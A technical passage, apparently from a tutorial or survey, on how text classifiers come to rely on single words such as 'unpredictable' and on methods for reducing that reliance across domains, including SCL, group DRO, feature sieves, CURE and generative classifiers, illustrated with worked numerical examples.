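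The pattern most strongly associated with a label was "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were ten times higher with this pattern, yet it failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily rely on a strong correlation. But the pattern might have passed with more examples, since they had only 27 usable pairs and the average effect was −7.4 points, larger than for two patterns that passed for BERT.

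The procedure can miss a classifier's reliance on opinion words. It found ten patterns in each of two sets of film reviews, nearly all of them lists of opinion words such as "superb" and "excellent". Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test, and none passed. Removing them changed the probabilities by less than one point on average. But each edit had to keep the review's label, so this result doesn't mean that BERT ignores "excellent".

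The procedure would miss "unpredictable" in the same way. If GPT-4o changed "an unpredictable plot" to "a plot that keeps you guessing", a film classifier would probably still label the review positive, so the word would appear to have no effect. Running the unmodified procedure on car reviews wouldn't help. The word is associated with negative labels there, so the program would check whether the classifier predicts "negative" too often. But the film classifier errs by predicting "positive" too often, and the program discards effects in the unexpected direction.

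### When every available text uses the word correctly

Suppose a developer has only film reviews, and "unpredictable" is praise in all of them. Deleting the word may then have the same effect on a classifier that relies on that word alone as on one that combines it with "plot", and any attribution method should rank the word highly for both.

If a classifier makes no mistakes on $n$ randomly chosen film reviews containing the word, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such reviews is below about $3/n$, or 0.3% for 1,000 reviews. However many film reviews we test, this bound applies only to film reviews, so the classifier could still get every complaint about steering wrong.

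Path patching can narrow down how the word affects the classifier's output by tracing its route through the network. But evidence that the classifier combines the word with "plot" doesn't show how it would combine it with "steering", which may not have appeared in its training data.

The developer can test the classifier on "the steering is unpredictable" in a minute. It is harder to know which words to test, since film reviewers use thousands that might mean something else to a driver or an accountant. Word lists from other domains can suggest candidates, such as "cold" for fridges. Searching the film reviews for rarer uses, such as a complaint about unpredictable sound, may also help. A classifier that handles those correctly has at least learned that the noun can matter, though it could still be wrong about cars.

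## What reduces the dependence on single words, and what cannot be repaired?

A developer whose film-review classifier calls "the steering is unpredictable" positive may have thousands of car reviews but no labels for them. Labelling reviews takes longer than collecting them, so much of the early work on adapting classifiers to new domains tried to use unlabelled text from the new domain instead.

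### Unlabelled reviews from the new domain

Structural correspondence learning (SCL) starts from words that indicate the same thing in both domains, which Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira (2006) call pivots in *Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning*. Typical pivots for sentiment are "good" and "terrible". In an example from *Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation* (2018), book reviewers praise a book as "well-written" and electronics reviewers praise a device as "reliable". If both words tend to occur with the same pivots, a classifier should treat them alike.

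The method has four steps:

1. Choose $m$ pivots that are frequent in the unlabelled text of both domains.
2. For each pivot, train a linear classifier to predict from the other words whether the pivot occurs in a text. This needs no human labels, because the text shows whether the pivot is there.
3. Put the $m$ weight vectors side by side in a matrix $W$ and find the $h$ directions that capture most of the variation among them. With the singular value decomposition $W = UDV^\top$, these are the first $h$ columns of $U$, and their transpose is the matrix $\theta$.
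4. Train the sentiment classifier on labelled reviews from the old domain, giving it both the original word features $x$ and the new features $\theta x$.

If "well-written" and "reliable" help predict the same pivots, they have similar effects on $\theta x$. A classifier that learns from book reviews to treat the features in $\theta x$ as positive will then also treat "reliable" as positive, even though no labelled review contained the word.

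The 2006 experiments dealt with labelling parts of speech. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, adapted the method to product reviews, mainly by choosing pivots that also predict the label in the old domain. They cut the extra error from changing domains by an average of 46% compared with an ordinary classifier, and by 30% compared with the original SCL. If the change of domain had lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points, a 46% cut would reduce that loss to 5.4 points. But those figures come from a version that also used 50 labelled reviews from the new domain to correct bad matches, so the improvement didn't come from unlabelled text alone.

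Later versions replaced the linear steps with neural networks. In *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2016), Ziser and Reichart trained a small network to compress a review's non-pivot words into a short vector and recover the pivots from it. This method clearly beat the older ones across 16 pairs of domains.

The gains vary. Tan and Cheng (2009), in *Improving SCL Model for Sentiment-Transfer Learning*, tried SCL on Chinese reviews of education, stocks and computers, with 100 hand-picked pivots. Average accuracy rose from 60.6% to 73.9%, although the baseline was a different type of classifier, which may explain part of the gain. Accuracy fell slightly in both transfers from computer reviews. In the transfer to stock reviews, it fell to 65.23%, exactly the share of negative reviews in that set, so the classifier may have labeled every review negative.

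Tan and Cheng blamed frequent topic words such as "stock" and "market", which occur with many pivots but express no opinion. When they gave 200 such words a tenth of their usual weight in step 2, the average rose to 83.7%.

A pivot whose polarity reverses causes a different problem. In the invented reviews, "unpredictable" looks like a good pivot, since it occurs in 50 of the 1,000 reviews in each domain and predicts the film labels. Suppose it often occurs with "twists" in film reviews and with "wobbles" in car reviews. SCL would then match "wobbles" with "twists", and the classifier would carry its positive weight for "twists" over to "wobbles". An ordinary film classifier would have ignored "wobbles" because it had never seen the word. The reversed pivot has therefore spread its error to a word that was harmless before. (One bad pivot among hundreds may do little damage, because step 3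 keeps mainly the patterns that many pivots share.)

*Domain-Adaptive Text Classification with Structured Knowledge from Unlabeled Data* (2022) tries to keep such words out by requiring a pivot to lean towards the same label in both domains. It scores each frequent word's polarity in each domain and picks the words whose average score is furthest from zero. If the score is the share of positive reviews minus the share of negative ones, "unpredictable" scores 0.6 for films and −0.8 for cars. Its average is only −0.1, so the method doesn't pick it.

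However, the car reviews are unlabelled, so the scores there must rely on predicted labels. If the classifier calls a car review positive because it contains "unpredictable", the word will seem to be praise in both domains and remain a pivot. The check works only when the rest of the review is clear enough to outweigh the word.

### When no single rule fits both domains

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what determines whether a classifier can move to a new domain. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ be the error of a rule $h$ in the old (source) domain and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error in the new (target) one. Leaving out a term for the limited size of the samples, they proved that

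$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h'}\left[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\right]$$

The distance $d(S,T)$ depends on which rules the classifier could learn. Any two of these rules disagree at some rate in each domain, and $d(S,T)$ is twice the largest difference between the two domains' rates, over all pairs of rules. It does not involve the labels, so it can be estimated from unlabelled text. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single rule achieves over both domains.

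Many adaptation methods try to reduce the distance by changing the representation until texts from the two domains look alike. The invented reviews show why this can't help a rule that uses only the word. Consider just the reviews that contain "unpredictable", of which 80% are positive for films and 10% for cars. The rule has two options:

| Rule | Error on films | Error on cars | Combined error |
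|---|---|---|---|
| Call every such review positive | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Call every such review negative | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

So $\lambda = 0.9$, and any such rule must have an error of at least 0.45 in one of the domains. Alignment cannot reduce the distance further, because the rule's input is the same word in every review and the distance is already zero. For the film rule, the bound is $0.2 + 0 + 0.9 = 1.1$, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The rule's actual error on cars is 0.9.

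If the rule can also use the noun, it can classify unpredictable plots as good and unpredictable steering as bad. Its errors are 0.2 and 0.1, which brings $\lambda$ down to 0.3. But if only film reviewers mention plots and only car reviewers mention steering, a rule that uses the noun can also distinguish the domains, so half the distance rises from 0 to its maximum of 1. The bound becomes 1.5, which is no better as a guarantee, even though a good rule now exists.

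A method that reduced this distance by making "plot" and "steering" indistinguishable to the classifier would bring back the first problem, because the classifier would again have to rely on the single word. Alignment is therefore safe when it removes differences that don't affect the sentiment, such as product names, but harmful when it removes differences that do.

Ben-David and colleagues point out that estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from the new domain, and anyone with enough of those would hardly need to adapt a classifier. They assumed $\lambda$ was negligible for Amazon reviews because one classifier could give all positive words positive weights and all negative words negative weights, whatever the product. This assumption is fair for most words but fails for some, including "unpredictable", and we can't tell from unlabelled reviews how many others there are.

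### Edited examples

If the training data lacks the evidence, people can write examples that supply it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while changing as little as possible, in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. A favourable review might keep its plot summary, the actors' names and most of its sentences, and change only the words that made it favourable.

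The unchanged words now occur once with each label. At the start of training, when the classifier is undecided, the positive version raises the weight of a shared word like "Spielberg" by 0.5 and the negative version lowers it by 0.5, so the two updates cancel. The words that differ appear in only one version, so their updates don't cancel.

A BERT classifier trained on the original reviews correctly classified 87.4% of new originals but 82.2% of their edited versions. After training on both original and edited reviews, it classified 88.5% of the originals and 95.1% of the edited versions correctly. However, the combined training set was twice as large. The same pool of workers also edited the training and test reviews, so some of the gain probably reflects their habits. These results are from 2020, and a current large model would start with higher accuracy.

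The effect of such pairs on how a classifier treats "unpredictable" depends on which word the editor changes. The easiest way to reverse "an unpredictable plot" is to write "a predictable plot", but adding more pairs like that would strengthen the link between "unpredictable" and praise that the classifier learned from film reviews. Changing "unpredictable plot" to "unpredictable steering" would teach the classifier that the word's sentiment depends on the noun it describes. Someone editing film reviews has no reason to make that change, so the developer has to know about cars before asking for it.

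### Known groups

A developer who already has some car reviews can make them count for more. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training data into groups by label and shortcut, and minimised the average loss of whichever group was doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \text{loss}_i(\theta)$$

During training, the method (group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO) raises the weight of groups with a high loss and lowers the others.

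In the earlier mixture of 95 film reviews and 5 car reviews, ordinary training raised the weight on the single word to 2.94, and by then the pull towards using context had shrunk from 50 to 9.5. A positive weight on the word makes the loss larger on the car reviews than on the film reviews, and a negative weight does the opposite, so the best weight under group DRO is zero. The classifier therefore remains undecided until it learns to use the context, and the pull towards context stays at 50.

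Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on sentence pairs in which negation words are a misleading sign of contradiction. Accuracy in the worst group rose from about 66% to 78%. They found that the method needs strong regularisation or early stopping. Otherwise, a large network can fit every group perfectly, and once all the losses are near zero, it makes no difference which group gets the most weight. With only five car reviews, the network would reach that point quickly.

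*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2023) describes a method that needs group labels only for a small set of examples. The method trains the network normally, freezes everything except the output layer, and refits that layer on data with equal-sized groups. On photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose from about 75% to 93%. On the sentence pairs with negation, it rose from about 66% to 75%, slightly less than with group DRO.

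Retraining only the output layer takes much less computation than retraining the whole network, but its success depends on what the frozen layers have learned. The output layer only adds up weighted features, so the new weights can use a feature for the complaint "unpredictable steering" if the final vector has one. If the vector has only separate features for "unpredictable" and "steering", no choice of output weights can represent the exclusive-or, for the same reason that an additive classifier can't.

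### When nobody has named the cue

Using group labels requires someone to know what the shortcut is. The same is true of two repairs described earlier: disabling the attention heads that respond to a name, and penalising the angle between the sentiment and shortcut directions. Keeping the weights close to their pretrained values doesn't require this knowledge, but it gives no way to find the exceptions.

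In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a first classifier's mistakes to find the exceptions. They train it briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and then train a second classifier, counting those examples several times. Across four image and text datasets, this closed on average about 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. The method still needed group labels on a small validation set to choose settings such as how much extra weight to give the mistakes.

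Ghaddar and colleagues use a small classifier on BERT's third layer for the same purpose. When this classifier gives an example's correct label a high probability $p$, the method treats the example as easy and reduces its weight to $1-p$. The main classifier can still use information from early layers.

In the 95/5 mixture, these methods have nearly the same effect as group DRO. Suppose the first or shallow classifier has learned only the word, so that it gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on each film review and 0.05 on each car review. The table leaves out the noise that Ghaddar and colleagues also add to some tokens. The last column again adds up the pull on the context when only the word has been learned, rescaled to a total weight of 100:

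| Method | Total weight of film reviews | Total weight of car reviews | Weight on the word | Pull on the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95 | 5 | 2.94 | 9.5 |
| Group DRO | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Train twice, mistakes count 19 times | 95 | 95 | 0 | 50 |
| Train twice, mistakes count 50 times | 95 | 250 | −0.97 | 40 |
| Shallow classifier, weight $1-p$ | 4.75 | 5 | −0.05 | 50 |

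The fourth row shows why the validation set matters. If the mistakes count too much, the word's weight changes sign, and the classifier starts with the car rule instead of the film rule.

The last row is almost balanced because a well-calibrated shallow classifier is about as confident as the shortcut is reliable. The same reweighting can also remove useful evidence. Suppose "moving" occurs in 90 positive film reviews and 10 negative ones, and a shallow classifier gives the positive ones a probability of 0.9. Their total weight falls to 9, while the negative ones keep a weight of 10. The word's log-odds weight drops from 2.20 to −0.11. The main classifier then loses real evidence of praise that was a good default for short reviews.

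A more basic limit applies when the training set contains only film reviews, because giving some reviews more weight can't add examples that are missing. The first classifier's mistakes would include sentences worth learning from, such as "an unpredictable mess", and any mislabelled reviews, but no complaints about steering.

### Erasing what an early layer can read

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, intervene in the early layers directly. They attach a small auxiliary network to an early layer and alternate between two steps:

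1. Train the auxiliary network to predict the label, so that it finds whatever simple features the layer offers.
2. Change the early layers until the auxiliary network can only guess, with equal probabilities for all labels.

Meanwhile, the main network continues to train on the task. With the easy features gone, its later layers have to use more complex ones. Accuracy improved by 11.4% in relative terms on a set of photographs chosen because they fool ordinary image networks, and by 3.2% on a set of action photographs with misleading backgrounds.

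Erasing an irrelevant cue such as a watermark is useful, but erasing a word can remove evidence before later layers combine it with the word's context. In film reviews, the difference between "predictable" and "unpredictable" predicts the label, so the sieve would try to hide that difference at the early layer. If it succeeded completely, the later layers could not tell the two words apart, whether they described a plot or steering.

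Whether the loss would be complete depends on the strength of the auxiliary network, since a deeper network may still detect a feature that the auxiliary one can't. The training data also matters. If films and cars were equally common and had opposite labels, the word alone wouldn't predict the label, and nothing would lead the sieve to remove it. So this method is riskiest for "unpredictable" when the training set is one-sided, which is also when a developer would most want help.

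### Removing a topic

Classifiers can also depend on topics, for example by treating food as a sign of approval. Kocak and colleagues designed CURE (2025) to reduce this dependence. GPT-4o first assigns a topic to each training review. CURE then passes the output of a frozen language model through a small network called the content extractor. A topic classifier predicts the topic from the extractor's output, and training pushes its predictions towards equal probabilities for every topic.

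An extractor could meet this goal by mapping all reviews to the same vector. To prevent that, a second network tries to reconstruct the original vector $x$, and the extractor's loss combines both aims:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{topic}} + \lambda\,\left\|\text{reconstruct}(\text{extract}(x)) - x\right\|^2$$

This $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms and is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in the bound. The terms conflict because a perfect reconstruction would also restore the topic. A final network then learns to make the original and extracted vectors similar, to a degree the developer can adjust.

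Kocak and colleagues trained on reviews with unevenly distributed topics and tested on reviews in which each topic was equally common among positive and negative labels. Their method raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 78.8% to 83.5% on film reviews and from 89.3% to 91.5% on Yelp. Every Yelp accuracy they report is a multiple of a quarter of a point, which suggests about 400 test reviews. The Yelp gain would then amount to nine more reviews classified correctly. Without the reconstruction term, RoBERTa got only 79.8% on Yelp, almost ten points below ordinary fine-tuning, so removing a shortcut carelessly can do more harm than leaving it in place.

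The test set covered different topics from the same sources, not a new domain in which words change polarity. A classifier often needs to know the topic to interpret such words correctly. Among the 100 pooled reviews that contain "unpredictable", knowing the domain led to 30 more correct classifications, and a method that removed the difference between films and cars could lose that gain.

CURE may avoid some of this damage because it works on the language model's output. The model may already have combined "unpredictable" and "steering" into a complaint by that point, and the complaint could remain after CURE removes the topic. The feature sieve acts at an early layer, where much less of that combining has happened. Nobody has tested either method on a polarity reversal.

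The method of Kocak and colleagues can strengthen a topic's influence as well as remove it. Most of the film reviews that GPT-4o labelled as humorous were positive, and the researchers argue that a classifier may reasonably treat humour as a sign of a positive review, since people tend to joke when they are pleased. They recommend strengthening a topic's influence when the training and test data share the same pattern, which a developer moving to a new domain can't assume.

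### Modelling the whole text

Another proposal changes what the classifier learns to predict. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of the label given the text. A generative classifier estimates the probability of the text given each label, and picks the label that makes the text most likely:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_j \ln p(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1},\, y)$$

Some researchers had suggested, mostly from experiments on images, that such classifiers avoid shortcuts because they have to account for the whole input, not just the first useful cue.

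Kasa, Raavi and colleagues at Amazon (2026) found the opposite in *Generative vs Discriminative*. They first compared a small generative network with an ordinary classifier of nearly equal size, using artificial data in which a shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time. The generative network did worse on the examples where the two disagreed. It also got worse as they added irrelevant inputs, and more data didn't fully fix this. Their explanation is that a generative model has to learn every regularity that goes with a label, including the spurious ones, whereas an ordinary classifier can ignore whatever it doesn't need.

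The formula suggests the same for a single word. If we ignore the earlier words, "unpredictable" contributes $\ln p(\text{word} \mid \text{positive}) - \ln p(\text{word} \mid \text{negative})$ to the comparison. With the film counts, this is $\ln 4$, which equals the word's log-odds weight. A generative classifier could do better by using the earlier words, but its training objective does not specifically penalize the shortcut.

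Kasa and colleagues had Claude rewrite film review sentences in the style of Shakespeare or of young internet users, and made style agree with sentiment in up to 90% of the training examples. When they assigned styles at random in the test, a generative GPT-2 got almost nothing right on the worst combination of style and sentiment, and BERT got about 27% right. Kasa and colleagues describe the models' overall accuracy as comparable, at around 90%. That figure can't describe the same test if the four combinations were equally common, because near-zero accuracy on one combination would limit the total to about 75%.

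They also used online comments labelled for toxicity, in which mentions of religion, race or sexuality are a misleading cue. The table gives accuracy in the worst group for networks of roughly BERT's size:

| Classifier | Trained from scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, scoring the text given each label | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, predicting the label after the text | 54.0% | 40.6% |
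| Masked model, filling in a hidden label | 44.2% | 50.0% |

The last two designs are intermediate. They learn to predict both the text's words and its label, but classify by predicting only the label. They did better than BERT in three of four cases. The ranking of these designs is uncertain because the text experiments used one random seed and the models differ in more than their training objective. The GPT-2 that learned actors' names in Eshuijs and colleagues' experiment also predicted the label after the text, so this design does not protect against a planted word.

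### What labels from the new domain add

All of these methods are limited to the information in the training data. Labels from the new domain add what is missing, and sometimes very few are enough. Among the invented car reviews, 5% contain "unpredictable" and 90% of those are negative. A random sample of 100 would include about five with the word, and there is a 99% chance that most of those five would be negative. For a word that occurs in one review in 1,000, finding five examples would take about 5,000 random reviews. It would be far quicker to search the unlabelled reviews for the word and label the first few dozen matches, provided the developer knows which word to search for.

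Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira's experiments on part-of-speech tagging show how much a small number of labels from the new domain can help. The experiments adapted a tagger from the *Wall Street Journal* to biomedical abstracts. Using about 40,000 labelled newspaper sentences and unlabelled text from both domains, SCL tagged 88.9% of the biomedical words correctly. A tagger trained on only 500 labelled biomedical sentences reached 94.5%, and combining the two sources raised this to 96.1%.

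No method could have closed all of that gap without biomedical labels. The biomedical data used two tags that the newspaper data didn't have, one of them for hyphens, and they applied to 1.8% of the words. A method couldn't have learned about these new tags from unlabelled text, however much it had. When a word's sentiment reverses in a new domain, the relationship between texts and labels changes in a similar way.

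Ben-David and colleagues also analysed how to combine a few labelled reviews from the new domain with many from the old one. Their learner minimises a weighted sum of the two training errors:

$$\alpha\,\hat\varepsilon_T(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat\varepsilon_S(h)$$

The best $\alpha$ grows with the number of target labels. Beyond roughly $d/A^2$ labels, where $d$ here measures the complexity of the classifier and $A$ combines the domain distance with $\lambda$, it is best in this analysis to ignore the old domain altogether. For a linear classifier with 1,600 word features and $A = 0.715$, the threshold is about 3,130 reviews. If reversals added 0.3 to $A$, it would fall to about 1,550. These numbers come from an upper bound and are too rough to plan by, but in experiments on Amazon reviews, reviews of a distant kind of product likewise no longer helped once enough target labels were available.

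In principle, a developer could learn from unlabelled car reviews that the sentiment of "unpredictable" has reversed, if the word often appears there beside "terrible". Hamilton and colleagues' SentProp uses this kind of evidence. SCL as described can't easily do so, because it gives the word the same features in both domains, but a method with separate features for the film word and the car word could. The inference depends on "terrible" being negative in both domains. If every opinion word had reversed in car reviews, including "terrible", the developer could have exactly the same texts with every label switched, and could not detect this from film labels and car texts alone.

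We know from outside the data that the sentiment of "terrible" hasn't reversed in the new domain. For less obvious words, such as "aggressive" or "soft", a developer may not know, and can only find out from labelled examples or someone familiar with the domain.

### Naming the domain

A one-word review such as "Unpredictable" doesn't show what the customer was reviewing. A shop usually has the product on record and can add its category to the input.

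The category helps only if the classifier has learned how to use it. The interaction term can't be determined from film reviews alone, so a classifier trained only on them could receive the word "car" with every review and still treat "unpredictable" as praise. A classifier trained on labelled reviews from both domains can use the category immediately. A large language model that learned during pretraining what drivers want from a car can too, although its developer would need labelled car reviews to check this.

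If nobody recorded the category, no method can recover it from the one word.
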